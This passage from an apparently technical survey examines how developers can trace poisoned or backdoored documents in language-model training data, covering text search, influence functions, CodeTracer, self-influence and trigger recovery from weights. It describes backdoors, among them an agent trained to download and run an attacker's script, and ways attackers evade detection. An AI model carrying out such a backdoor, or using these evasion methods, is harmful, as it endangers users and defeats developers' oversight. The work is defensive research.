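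The bad output is a safer query than a planted document the developer has already found, since the bad output is what the developer wants to explain. With Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, using a planted image as the query instead lowered recall from 19.4% to 8.4%, and the attack remained fully effective after retraining. Using a planted image did work on CIFAR-100, and this approach can also work when the trigger looks the same in training and in use.

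All these tests used images, and applying the method to text isn't straightforward. An image classifier chooses from a short list of labels, whereas a prompt has countless possible answers. Distorting a prompt may also destroy the trigger or leave it intact, depending on the wording. False alarms are a bigger problem. The lowest false-alarm rate in the table, for BadNet on CIFAR-100, is about 1.1% of the clean images. At that rate, a corpus of 260 million documents would produce about 3 million false alarms.

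### Text search and influence

The developer should try a text search before computing any gradients. Chang and colleagues compared text search with gradient-based tracing on all of C4, using about 5,400 factual questions. The text search methods were BM25, which matches words, and Gecko, which compares text embeddings.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Questions with a fact-stating passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
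|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

The reciprocal rank is 1 if the first passage listed states the fact, 1/2 if the second is the first that does, and so on. To measure the change in probability, the researchers trained the finished model for one extra step on each of the top ten passages separately, then averaged the changes. BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, while TrackStar found passages that raised the probability more. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences known to state the fact raised the probability less than TrackStar's choices did (+0.52% against +0.90%).

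Both comparisons are biased. The factual questions favor BM25, because a passage that states a fact usually contains the same names as the question. Measuring the effect of a single training step favors TrackStar, because a gradient product estimates that effect. Chang and colleagues used a single step because retraining the model without the passages would have taken far too much compute, so the result doesn't show which passages the model originally learned the answer from.

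A search for planted documents is closer to the first measure than to the second, because the developer wants to find the documents whether or not another training step on one of them would change the model. If the trigger is a literal string that occurs only in planted documents, an exact search finds every planted document that contains it, with no false alarms. Masking doesn't affect the result, because the search doesn't measure how much each document contributed.

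BM25 also works well, even if the developer pastes in the whole prompt. It weights a word by roughly ln(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word. In a corpus of 260 million documents, a trigger word found in 250 of them has a weight of about 13.9, and a word found in every tenth document has a weight of 2.3. However, a search engine that indexes only words may ignore a trigger made of punctuation or unusual symbols. In that case, the developer can delete parts of the prompt until the bad output disappears, then run an exact search for the part whose removal stopped it.

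Text search is less useful if the trigger is a topic, a style or a common phrase, since too many harmless documents match it. If the output contains something rare, such as a web address, the developer can search for that instead. Otherwise, the developer needs a way to find documents that show the same behaviour in different words.

### Tracing backdoored code completions

Code is a good test of such a search because programs that do the same thing can be written in many ways. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool for models that suggest the next lines of a program. It starts from a report of one unsafe suggestion and the code that came before it, then searches the fine-tuning data without using gradients.

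First, a language model writes a structured description of the unsafe suggestion, which includes the type of weakness, a plain version of the code and ways it might be disguised. Next, a code encoder converts the unsafe snippet and every function in the training files into lists of numbers that reflect what the code does, and compares the snippet with each function. A file's score is that of its most similar function, so a short malicious passage can still give a long file a high score. CodeTracer keeps the 500 highest-scoring files. Finally, the language model checks each one for the same unsafe behaviour.

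For the main tests, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the CodeGen model on 80,000 ordinary Python files and 20 planted ones (140 for TrojanPuzzle, an attack that needs several variants of each file). They tested each of eight attacks with three code weaknesses: inserting unchecked text into web pages, disabling the check of a server's identity, and opening a program to connections from any network. Some attacks hid the unsafe code in comments or encoded the names of software libraries.

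CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files in any test, while the ten competing methods missed between 17% and 100%. After the researchers removed the files CodeTracer flagged, the attack success rate fell from between 17% and 89% to 3% or less. One search took up to 47 seconds and cost about $0.33.

CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files per test. With 20 planted files, its precision was only about 22% to 44%, even though the false positive rate rounds to zero. A person could easily read all the flagged files. Some of the clean files may contain the same unsafe coding practice by accident. CodeTracer can't distinguish these from planted files because it doesn't measure what the model learned from each file.

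The researchers also repeated the test with 8 million clean files and the same number of planted ones, and report that CodeTracer still traced the planted files accurately. With 20 planted files, that is 2.5 per million, close to the one per million in the earlier web corpus example. The fixed shortlist helps at this scale because it limits false alarms however large the corpus is. It also limits how many planted files the search can find, so a shortlist of 500 would be too short for an attack that planted more than 500 files.

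The comparison provides little evidence about influence estimation. Many of the competing methods were designed to trace an answer to documents in the prompt or in a search system, not to training data. Gao and colleagues left out gradient methods because developers don't usually store gradients during fine-tuning, but a developer can recompute them from the finished model, as TrackStar does. The tests also covered only fine-tuning data. Web text is more varied, and judging whether two passages of prose would train a model to behave the same way may be harder than judging whether two functions share a security flaw.

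### Planted texts that don't contain the behaviour

Text search and CodeTracer both assume that the planted documents show the trigger or the bad behaviour in some form. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) showed in *Winter Soldier* that this isn't always true. They trained language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters to give a secret response to a secret prompt, neither of which appeared in the training data. The planted texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens and shared no sequence of words or tokens with either the prompt or the response. The researchers intended the method to let the owner of a data set find out whether somebody had trained a model on it, but they point out that an attacker could use the method too.

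A text search for the secret prompt or response would find none of these documents. A search by meaning would probably fail too, because the documents share no meaning with either. Even if the documents reached the shortlist, CodeTracer's last step would reject them because they don't contain the behaviour it looks for.

Influence estimation doesn't depend on any resemblance between the output and the documents, so in principle it could find these documents when every text-based search fails. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test any attribution method, so this is an inference. Redundant documents would still mask one another's influence. A developer who ranked the corpus correctly might also dismiss the top documents, because nothing in them would explain the output. Only retraining without them would show whether they caused it. However, a quality classifier or a perplexity filter could remove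 the texts planted in this experiment.

### Behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning

The bad output usually comes from a finished assistant or agent, while the planted documents were in the pretraining data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor through every stage from pretraining to the finished agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent download and run a script from the attacker's web address.

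The researchers tried two triggers. One is a row of rare punctuation marks, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read them. The other is any file path that contains the word "anthropic", which could appear in an ordinary request from a user at that company. The table gives results for the largest model, averaged over three training runs. Under the first measure, the attacker succeeds on a prompt if at least one of 32 sampled answers contains the command. The second measure is the share of all answers that contain it.

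| Trigger and measure | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, at least one of 32 | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| File path, all answers | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, at least one of 32 | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, all answers | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

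The backdoor was much harder to see before fine-tuning, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the fact that the pretrained model had not yet learned the format of the agent's conversations. The three runs behind the 30.2% average also differed widely. One reached 85.0% and another only 1.3%, so the third must have been at about 4%. In most cases the developer would therefore have to take the query from the finished agent. The file-path trigger suits the method with a judge because about half of the agent's answers are bad and half are not. With the rare string, the developer would need about 56 samples to get one bad answer.

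The most effective planted documents state in ordinary prose that the command belongs with the trigger, for example in the description of a software change. Documents that imitated a conversation with an agent did much worse, at 3.2% instead of 92.7% for the file-path trigger. A search for conversations in which an agent misbehaves would therefore miss the more dangerous kind. But in these experiments the command always contained the same web address, so a developer who had seen it once could find the documents with an exact search for that address.

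This attack used far more documents than the gibberish backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, the corpus contained 2,500 planted documents, so the main experiments used about 500,000. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model still produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, but only in a single training run.

### Attribution across training stages

If the output comes from a fine-tuned model, the cause could also be in the fine-tuning data. That data is usually much smaller than the pretraining corpus, so searching it first makes sense. To trace the output to a pretraining document, a gradient method has to estimate how the document's effect on the pretrained model carried over to the fine-tuned one.

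*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the simplest approach, which computes the gradients of both the query and the pretraining document in the fine-tuned model. This approach treats the document as if it had been part of the fine-tuning data, and it fails if fine-tuning replaced the model's output layer, because the model can then no longer predict the document's tokens.

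Their alternative treats fine-tuning as if it included a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters. Let θ_pt and θ_ft be the parameters after pretraining and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned parameters then minimise

L_ft(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ_pt‖²,

where L_ft is the average loss on the fine-tuning data and α is the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, the slope is zero:

∇L_ft(θ_ft) + α(θ_ft − θ_pt) = 0.

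Suppose that leaving out a document shifts the pretrained parameters by Δ_pt. The fine-tuned parameters then shift by some amount Δ_ft. If H_ft is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, keeping the slope at zero requires

H_ft Δ_ft + α(Δ_ft − Δ_pt) ≈ 0, and therefore Δ_ft ≈ α(H_ft + αI)⁻¹ Δ_pt.

The ordinary influence function gives Δ_pt. Putting the two together, and using the log-probability of the output q as the measure,

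influence(z) ≈ (α/N) ∇L(q, θ_ft) · (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_pt),

where H_pt is the Hessian of the pretraining loss. The query's gradient comes from the fine-tuned model and the document's gradient from the pretrained one. Ruis and colleagues combined gradients from the two models in the same way, but this formula also accounts for the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. Bao and colleagues leave out the constant in front, which doesn't affect the ranking, and approximate both Hessians with EK-FAC.

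The new factor may explain why backdoors survive. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature c, a share α/(α + c) of the original shift remains. That share is a tenth when c is nine times α and rises to nearly all of the shift as c approaches zero. Clean fine-tuning data doesn't contain the trigger, so its loss should be almost flat in directions that matter only when the trigger is present. This would fit Hu and colleagues' finding that two further stages of clean training left the file-path backdoor almost unchanged.

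The formula depends on the fine-tuned parameters staying close to the pretrained ones, but real fine-tuning normally has no penalty to keep them there. The agents in the study by Hu and colleagues also went through three stages after pretraining. In principle, each stage adds another factor of the same form, with its own Hessian and approximation error. Bao and colleagues tested the method on factual questions, where it did better than the one-stage formula, and on example answers from a 3-billion-parameter assistant, but neither test involved planted documents.

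To avoid computing a gradient for every pretraining document, the program first uses a text-embedding model to select documents similar in meaning to the query, then computes influence only for those. This makes sense when a developer wants to know which sources support an answer. For finding planted documents, however, it has the same weakness as text search, because the first step would probably discard texts like those in *Winter Soldier* before the program computed their influence.

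## Searching when no bad output has been seen

A developer who has seen no suspicious output has none to trace, so they must estimate influence on some other measure of the model's behaviour. The obvious measures don't reveal a backdoor. For example, the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned wrote normally without the trigger, so leaving out all 250 planted documents would hardly change the loss on ordinary text. This is worse than masking, because the true influence of the whole group on that loss is close to zero, and a more accurate estimate wouldn't help find the documents.

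How long a developer goes without seeing a bad output depends partly on the trigger. If the trigger occurs in ordinary work, like the file path in Hu and colleagues' experiments, a user may set it off by accident and report what happened. A backdoor triggered by a rare string, such as the gibberish backdoor, can go unnoticed until the attacker uses it.

A developer who hasn't seen a bad output needs a substitute for it. Clean text can serve if the poison affects how the model handles clean text. The developer could also use each document itself, a list of feared behaviours, or a trigger recovered from the model.

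### Clean text as the query

Some poisons have no trigger and change the model's answers for everyone. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, studied such poisons in models that summarise documents. They fine-tuned nine models on six collections of news, encyclopedia and scientific text, with up to 30,000 examples at a time. Each poisoned example paired an unchanged document with an altered summary that reversed the document's tone, contained toxic language, changed a fact, or portrayed a demographic group unfairly.

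Their defence first uses DataInf, the fast approximation from the Llama 2 tests described earlier, to estimate each training example's influence on 1,000 clean documents. It ranks the examples by the absolute size of that influence, so those that help the model most rank alongside those that harm it most. The top 20% then go through automatic checks for the four kinds of damage. For example, a sentiment classifier flags a summary whose tone is the opposite of the document's. Finally, up to 50 steps of unlearning make the model less likely to produce the flagged summaries.

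Thota and Nilizadeh state in their description of the method that the top 20% contains 87% to 89% of the poisoned examples and the top 10% contains 71% to 73%. Their detailed results, for data with 10% poison, are lower. The table gives the range of these results over the nine models.

| Altered summaries | Share in the top 10% | Share in the top 20% | Precision after the checks | Recall after the checks |
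|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed tone | 62–69% | 80–86% | 90–95% | 88–93% |
| Toxic language | 58–66% | 76–83% | 91–96% | 89–94% |
| Changed fact | 56–64% | 74–81% | 88–92% | 86–90% |
| Unfair portrayal | 53–61% | 71–78% | 86–90% | 84–88% |

The last column can't refer to all the poisoned examples, because the checks cover only the top 20% of the ranking and miss any ranked lower. If it refers to the poisoned examples that reached the checks, the whole procedure finds about 60% to 80% of the total.

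Unlearning removed the bad behaviour in about 85% of cases and hardly affected the quality of other summaries. An attacker can partly evade the ranking by spreading the poison evenly over examples with high, medium and low influence. When Thota and Nilizadeh did this, recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%.

In a web corpus, a top-20% cut leaves too much text to check. C4 has 365 million documents, so 73 million would remain. Even if 220 of 250 planted documents (88%) made the cut, they would make up only three in a million of the remaining documents, compared with 0.7 in a million in the whole corpus. The checks would then have to be extremely accurate. The figures in the table imply that the procedure wrongly flagged about 1% of the clean examples. At that rate, it would wrongly flag more than 3 million documents in C4.

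The cut may not save any computation either. It made sense in the study because the toxicity check uses a model with 12 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as some of the summarisation models. But if the model under investigation has 8 billion parameters, a checker of the same size could process all of C4 with a third of the operations that the ranking needs, because checking requires no backward pass.

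Clean text is the wrong query for finding the gibberish backdoor. A random 20% of the corpus would contain about 50 of the 250 planted documents, and there is little reason to expect the top 20% of the ranking to contain many more. The random tokens have large gradients, which might lift some of the planted documents into the top 20%, but would lift every other page of noise too.

### Changing the test inputs

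*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Jiawei Li, 2026) also starts from ordinary test inputs, but checks how influence changes when those inputs are altered. If a test sentence is negated, a clean training example that supported the old answer should work against the new one, so its influence should change sign. Li looks for training examples whose influence is strong and stays the same after the change, on the theory that the model has tied them to a trigger rather than to the meaning of the sentence.

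In the first test, Li fine-tuned T5-small, a small language model, on 50,000 examples from ten tasks. In 1,000 of them, the name "James Bond" replaced a person's name and the label was always positive. Li used EK-FAC to estimate influence on 100 test sentences, then again after adding "Sorry, NOT" before each sentence and "!!!" after it. The method flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisons, a precision of 3.5% compared with 2% for picking at random. Li also used the 100 sentences with the most trigger words, which a developer who knew nothing about the attack couldn't have chosen.

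The revised method uses six transformations. Some negate the sentence, while others only paraphrase it or reorder its clauses. Li tested two ways of combining them on 1,000 film-review examples, 33 of them poisons. Flagging the examples whose influence varied most across the transformations found all 33, with a precision of 66%. Flagging only those that looked suspicious under several kinds of transformation found 91% of the poisons with no false alarms.

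These results are hard to interpret. The original idea was that a poison's influence stays constant, but the first rule treats varying influence as the sign of a poison. Li suggests that the transformations interact with the trigger in different ways, which doesn't explain why constant influence identified poisons before. The second rule's results list three missed poisons and no false alarms, which would give an accuracy of 99.7%, not the reported 95.0%.

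According to the abstract, removing 1% to 3% of the data brings the model close to normal. In the film-review test, Li removed the 50 examples that the first rule flagged (5% of the 1,000) and fine-tuned again for ten epochs. The share of positive predictions returned to the level of a clean model.

A test on school mathematics is more informative because the queries were just the first 100 test problems. Li poisoned 1% of the roughly 7,500 word problems in GSM8K, then fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, a small programming model, on the full set. In the poisoned problems, "James Bond" replaced people's names and the answer was "James Bond always wins". Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisoned, as were 15 of the top 100. After Li removed those 100 examples and retrained, the planted answer never appeared and accuracy on the mathematics problems was unchanged.

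Li's removal left roughly 60 of the 75 poisons in the data. Perhaps the 15 that Li removed had caused most of the effect, as a minority of the images did in the Witches' Brew test. But Li reports no run with 100 random examples removed, so some other difference between the two training runs could also explain the result. On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, Li tried only a simple threshold on influence. It found every poison, but its precision was only 5.9% in data with 5% poison, so it must have flagged about 85% of the examples.

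In the mathematics result, poisons were 1% of the data and 15% of the top 100, a 15-fold enrichment. With 250 planted documents in C4, the same enrichment would produce a list in which about one document in 100,000 was planted. That enrichment might also be harder to achieve in C4. Word problems are full of people's names, so ordinary test problems may come close to setting off a trigger that is itself a name. Ordinary web text has no such connection with a rare string, and the gibberish documents would fail the condition that their influence be strong.

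### A document's influence on itself

A developer can avoid choosing a query by letting each document serve as its own. Self-influence estimates how much worse the model would predict a document if the document had been absent from training:

self-influence(z) ≈ (1/N) ∇L(z, θ̂) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

A document's self-influence is high when the model could learn its text only from that document, but planted documents usually teach the model the same thing. In the earlier example of ten numbers, a single planted 10 among nine zeros has a self-influence of (1/10) × (1/2) × 18² = 16.2, and each zero has 0.2. With two planted 10s the values are 12.8 and 0.8, and with three they are 9.8 and 1.8. The ratio of a planted 10's self-influence to a zero's falls from 81 to 16 to about 5, so an attacker who plants more documents makes each one less conspicuous.

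The gibberish backdoor is an unusually favourable case, because each planted document contains several hundred random tokens that no other document helps to predict. The planted documents should therefore have high self-influence, but so should pages with serial numbers, encoded files or long tables. If only one clean document in 10,000 scored as high, the 250 planted documents in C4 would be mixed with about 36,500 clean ones, for a precision of 0.7%. A perplexity filter would find much the same documents with less computation. If the backdoor instead made the model switch to fluent German, the planted documents would be harder to find because they would not contain random tokens.

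The closest experimental evidence is discouraging. Li checked the 1,000 training examples with the highest loss, which tend to have large gradients, and found no poisons among them. After ten epochs of training on the data, the model had probably learned to associate "James Bond" with a positive label, so the poisons had low loss.

Since planted documents reinforce one another, a developer could look for groups instead of unusual individuals. *TraceGuard* (2026) develops this idea for pairs of images and captions. Its analysis relates the strength of an attack to how often a pattern occurs and whether the examples' gradients point the same way. The developer doesn't know in advance which gradients to compare, so the method looks for related examples using fixed embeddings of the images and text. Natural repetition can produce the same signs, and the analysis doesn't guarantee that poisons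 will stand out. On the web, 250 documents that share a string would be a small group compared with the millions of sites that share cookie notices and page templates.

### A list of feared behaviours

A developer can also query with examples of what an attacker might want. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) describes such a search of fine-tuning data, with unsafe answers as the queries. A training example scores highly if it makes the model more likely to produce those answers. In one test, 97 of about 41,800 examples were unsafe, and the 100 highest-scoring examples included just over 50 of them. When answers are long, the method has to give the harmless tokens less weight, as in a query for a known output.

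The obvious alternative is to screen the data with a safety classifier, but neither approach is always better. Classifiers did better on XSTest, one of the sets of unsafe examples in that study. *DATE-LM* tested retraining after removing 30 training examples, chosen either by a gradient method called LESS or by the classifier WildGuard. In one of the benchmark's settings, removing the examples LESS chose produced the safer model.

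These searches work best when the training examples openly show the behaviour on the list, so they suit a planted preference between two companies better than the gibberish backdoor. To find the backdoor, the developer would have to think to look for gibberish and use random text as the query, without the trigger. Planted documents might score above ordinary prose, but so would all the accidental noise in the corpus. The unsafe examples were also about 3,400 times as common in the test data as 250 planted documents would be in C4.

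### Recovering the trigger by sampling

A developer who recovers the trigger can enter it, observe the bad output, and trace that output with the methods for known outputs. Li and colleagues tested influence functions on language models using queries that included the trigger. Influence methods were good at finding the poisoned examples when there was one trigger, but became much worse as the number of different triggers grew. If the trigger is a rare string, an exact text search is enough to find the poisoned documents.

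One way to look for the trigger is to let the model write freely, in case it reproduces some of the poison it has memorised. A scanner called Trigger-in-the-Haystack relies on this idea. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short samples had anything to do with the backdoor, and that text would not have set it off. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) found that reconstructing triggers from memorised poison exposed two of four models whose poison was tied to a trigger string, but none of 18 whose poison was tied to a whole task, such as writing verse.

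Finding the gibberish backdoor would need many more samples. If the model reproduced the frequencies of its corpus, and that corpus had 260 million documents, it would write something like a planted document about once in a million attempts. A developer who sampled 3 million documents would therefore expect about three useful ones. At 1,000 tokens per document, sampling them from a 13-billion-parameter model takes 7.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than half a percent of the number used to train it. Generating text uses the hardware less efficiently than training does, so sampling would take a larger share of the training time. Software can easily recognise gibberish, but the model also imitates harmless noise from the web, and its probabilities may be inaccurate for anything this rare.

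*SCOUT* (2025) looks for trigger words in the training data instead. It trains a temporary model and adds up how strongly each word pushes predictions towards a target class. This requires a classification task with known classes, which pretraining doesn't have.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers a trigger without running the suspect model. The method assumes that the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a trusted base model. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a particular token, the weights that process this token in the early layers should have changed unusually strongly for it. For each token t, Khilar calculates

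salience(t) = ‖ΔW x(t)‖,

where ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted reference, and x(t) is what the layer typically receives when the model reads t. The program measures x(t) on the base model.

Raw salience is a poor guide because fine-tuned versions of a model tend to change in similar ways. The scores from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares several clean versions to find each token's normal salience, then calculates how many standard deviations above normal the token's salience is in the suspect version. The method takes each token's highest score across the early layers and reports the top-ranked token that consists of at least three letters.

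The method's top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tested on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. In a separate check on three backdoors, the method recovered all three when it included the comparison between clean versions and none when it didn't. An attacker who controlled the training could defeat the method by penalizing the trigger's salience. When this was tested on two triggers, the backdoor still worked every time, but neither trigger ranked first.

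An attacker who only plants web pages can't add such a penalty, so in this respect a pretrained model should be easier to examine. The main obstacle is that there is no clean model to compare it with. Pretraining starts from random weights, so the change since the start includes everything the model has learned. A second model trained from a different random start can't serve as a reference, because its neurons don't correspond to those of the first. Neurons do correspond between two checkpoints from the same run, but the planted documents are spread over the whole run. If the developer divided it into 100 intervals, each would contain two or three of the 250, so none would provide a clean baseline.

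The signal may also be too weak. Khilar's poison had about 260 triggered examples, close to the 250 documents of the gibberish backdoor, but the model saw each example six times, and together they made up an eighth of the training data. In pretraining, the weight changes from 250 documents would have to stand out from those caused by hundreds of millions of others. Khilar also tested no model above 0.5 billion parameters and kept the token embeddings fixed. Pretraining changes the embeddings too, so part of the trace could end up there. The method reports only tokens made of letters, so it would never report a trigger made of punctuation, like the rare string that Hu and colleagues used.

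It is also uncertain whether a backdoor learned in pretraining leaves a separate trace. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, examined models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters with language-switching backdoors planted during pretraining. They identified the ten attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Between three and six heads were on both lists, which suggests that the backdoor largely uses mechanisms the model already has. A gibberish backdoor could use different ones. The part that recognises the trigger might still be distinctive, but nobody has recovered a trigger from these models' weights.

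The method could fit better when a developer continues pretraining an older model on newly crawled text. The older checkpoint would be the base, if the developer had reason to trust it. To learn what changes are normal, the developer would also have to continue training it several times on text known to be clean. Khilar needed five such versions and a separate reference, and at pretraining scale each would be a substantial training run.

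## How detection power changes with corpus size and the number of planted documents

Whatever query a developer uses, the search ranks the planted documents against every clean document in the corpus. If the corpus grows while the number of planted documents stays the same, more clean documents can rank above them. Planting more documents gives the developer more to find, but it also changes how high each one scores.

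### False alarms in a growing corpus

Suppose an attacker has planted 250 documents in C4 and reviewers can read 10,000. The detector can wrongly flag at most about 10,000 of C4's 365 million documents, a false-alarm rate of 0.003%. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens would contain about 34 billion documents of the same length. At the same rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 940,000 documents, and reviewers would have to read a list 94 times as long to find the same 250. To keep the list at 10,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.00003%.

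The distribution of the clean scores determines how much harder this makes the search. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, which is the most favourable assumption, the highest of N scores is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. This formula gives 4.3 for 10,000 documents, 6.3 for C4 and 7.0 for 34 billion documents, slightly above the typical values of about 3.8, 5.9 and 6.6. Either way, going from C4 to the 34-billion-document corpus, which is 94 times as large, raises the highest clean score by only 0.7 standard deviations.

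Reviewers who read the 10,000 highest-scoring documents can find a planted document even if some clean ones score higher. To be among those 10,000, a document must score at least 4.0 standard deviations above the clean mean in C4 and 5.0 in the larger corpus. If the planted documents' scores average 7 and vary as much as the clean ones, nearly all of them make the list in both corpora. If they average 5, the share on the list falls from 83% in C4 to 50% in the larger corpus, and if they average 3, it falls from 15% to about 2%. The larger corpus therefore causes a greater proportional drop in detection when the signal is weak.

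### Long and repetitive documents

Web text probably produces many more extreme scores than a normal distribution would. Suppose the share of clean documents scoring above t is proportional to 1/t⁴. The cut-off for a list of fixed length then grows with the fourth root of N, so it triples between C4 and the larger corpus instead of rising by a quarter. Cosine scores can't keep growing like this because they can't exceed 1, but raw gradient products have no upper limit.

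Document length is one cause of extreme scores, so TrackStar scales every gradient to unit norm. In C4 tests by Chang and colleagues, this scaling alone raised the mean reciprocal rank of a gradient-product score from 0.003 to 0.252.

Scaling doesn't solve the problem of repetition. Imagine a passage of 400 tokens whose gradients all have the same length and point in unrelated directions. Their sum is √400 = 20 times as long as each one. If just one token's gradient points the same way as the query's, the passage's cosine score is 1/20 = 0.05. If that token occurs 20 times, the score becomes

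20 / √(20² + 380) ≈ 0.72.

The effect is smaller in practice because the model soon learns to expect the repeated token, which shrinks that token's gradient. Even so, Chang and colleagues found repetitive passages near the top of some lists and suspect that many slightly relevant statements added up to a high score.

Clean documents also resemble one another, so their scores are not independent. If a notice that happens to match the query appears on 20,000 pages, those pages alone could fill the list twice. The reviewers can avoid this by grouping pages that score highly because of the same passage and reading one from each group. This also works for planted documents that share a passage, since reviewers who identify one can find the rest in its group.

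### From 300 candidates to 19.6 million

Chang and colleagues also showed how misleading a test with few candidates can be. Earlier work had tested how well TRAK could find sentences that state a fact among only 300 unrelated ones. When they repeated this test, TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.401, but it fell to 0.001 when TRAK searched all 19.6 million sentences in the data set.

The larger number of candidates could by itself explain a drop of this size. If an unrelated sentence has a 0.5% chance of outscoring the correct one, then 1.5 of 300 will do so on average, and the correct sentence will usually be near the top. Among 19.6 million candidates, the same rate puts about 98,000 ahead of it, so a method that looks good in the small test can be useless in the large one.

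The method also matters, since TrackStar reached 0.365 on the same 19.6 million sentences. Chang and colleagues attribute TRAK's poor result largely to two design choices. TRAK takes gradients of a measure designed for classifiers, with a correction for each passage instead of each token, and it doesn't scale gradients to length one. A plain dot product of loss gradients reached 0.064, and just scaling the gradients raised this to 0.266.

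TrackStar's result is encouraging for a search for planted documents. It put a correct sentence in its top ten for 49.6% of the questions, even though an average of only 2.5 sentences in the set stated a given fact. That is about one in 8 million, whereas 250 planted documents in C4 would be one in 1.5 million. But each correct sentence shares names with the question and is too short for unrelated text to dilute its score, and BM25, which matches words, succeeded for 77.3% of the questions.

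### Harmful examples among harmless ones

The 2024 tests on Llama 2 by Li and colleagues, described earlier, were much less encouraging, even though they had at most 250 candidates. Each table cell gives results with 20, 60 and 230 harmless examples. LiSSA is a step-by-step calculation of the kind Koh and Liang used, and representation similarity compares the model's internal states. The last row is calculated.

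| Method | Harmful example ranked first | Share of the 20 harmful examples in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | 95.0%, 29.2%, 0.1% | 65.4%, 32.8%, 13.4% |
| LiSSA | 95.0%, 40.8%, 0.3% | 65.5%, 33.8%, 14.3% |
| DataInf | 92.5%, 52.5%, 7.3% | 58.8%, 24.0%, 13.6% |
| Representation similarity | 97.5%, 97.5%, 97.7% | 97.9%, 49.7%, 51.3% |
| Random order | 50%, 25%, 8% | 50%, 25%, 8% |

In a set of 250 examples, 230 of them harmless, the gradient product and LiSSA ranked a harmful example first far less often than chance, although their top 20 contained more harmful examples than chance would give. The most likely reason is that, even in a set this small, one or a few harmless examples had such large gradients that their extreme scores put them first for almost every query. For example, both methods ranked an explanation of linear regression first for an answer about insider trading.

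Li and colleagues also tested backdoors with one, three and five triggers, such as "sudo mode" at the end of a request. They counted a result as correct only if the example ranked first had the same trigger as the query. On Llama 2, DataInf's accuracy fell from 73% with one trigger to 26% with five, and the gradient product's fell from 72% to 43%. On Mistral, the accuracy of all three gradient-based methods fell from around 80% to between 16% and 20%. If the five triggers were equally common, a method that always ranked a poisoned example first, regardless of its trigger, would score 20%. Some of the decline may therefore come from confusing one trigger with another, which matters less to a developer who wants to remove every poisoned example.

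Representation similarity was correct every time on Llama 2, whatever the number of triggers, and 95.7% of the time on Mistral with five triggers. It was worse at finding the whole set of harmful examples. On Mistral, the share of harmful examples in its top 20 fell from 98.4% to 16.1% as harmless examples were added. The test also favoured this method, because the harmful queries and training examples came from the same collection and the triggered queries contained the same strings as the poison.

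### Later tests by the same group

A follow-up paper, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), added gradient information to representation similarity. Its method, RepT, describes each example by two vectors from one layer of the model. The first is the internal state at the last token of the prompt, and the second shows how the state at the first token of the answer would have to change to make that answer more likely. RepT ranks training examples by how closely their vectors match those of the bad output.

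The researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ordinary instructions mixed with a small share of backdoored ones. On every model, at least 99.7% of RepT's 250 highest-ranked examples were poisoned. The methods based on parameter gradients reached only 4% to 8%, mostly close to the 5% that random selection would give if about 5% of the data was poisoned. For harmful examples without a trigger, LESS had 90% precision in its top ten on Llama 2, compared with 3.5% for TracIn. LESS scales gradients to length one, so its better result fits the explanation that a few large gradients distorted the earlier rankings, though LESS and TracIn also differ in other ways.

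It isn't clear how to use RepT on a pretraining corpus, because a web page has no boundary between prompt and answer. RepT would have to compare many positions in each document, which would require more storage and give every clean document many chances to match by chance.

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set a harder task that also changes how to read the 2024 results. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions. In 500 of them, a trigger phrase appeared with a particular kind of heading, and the answer was wrong. Another 500 had the trigger with a different heading and a correct answer, so a method that looked only for the trigger would flag both groups.

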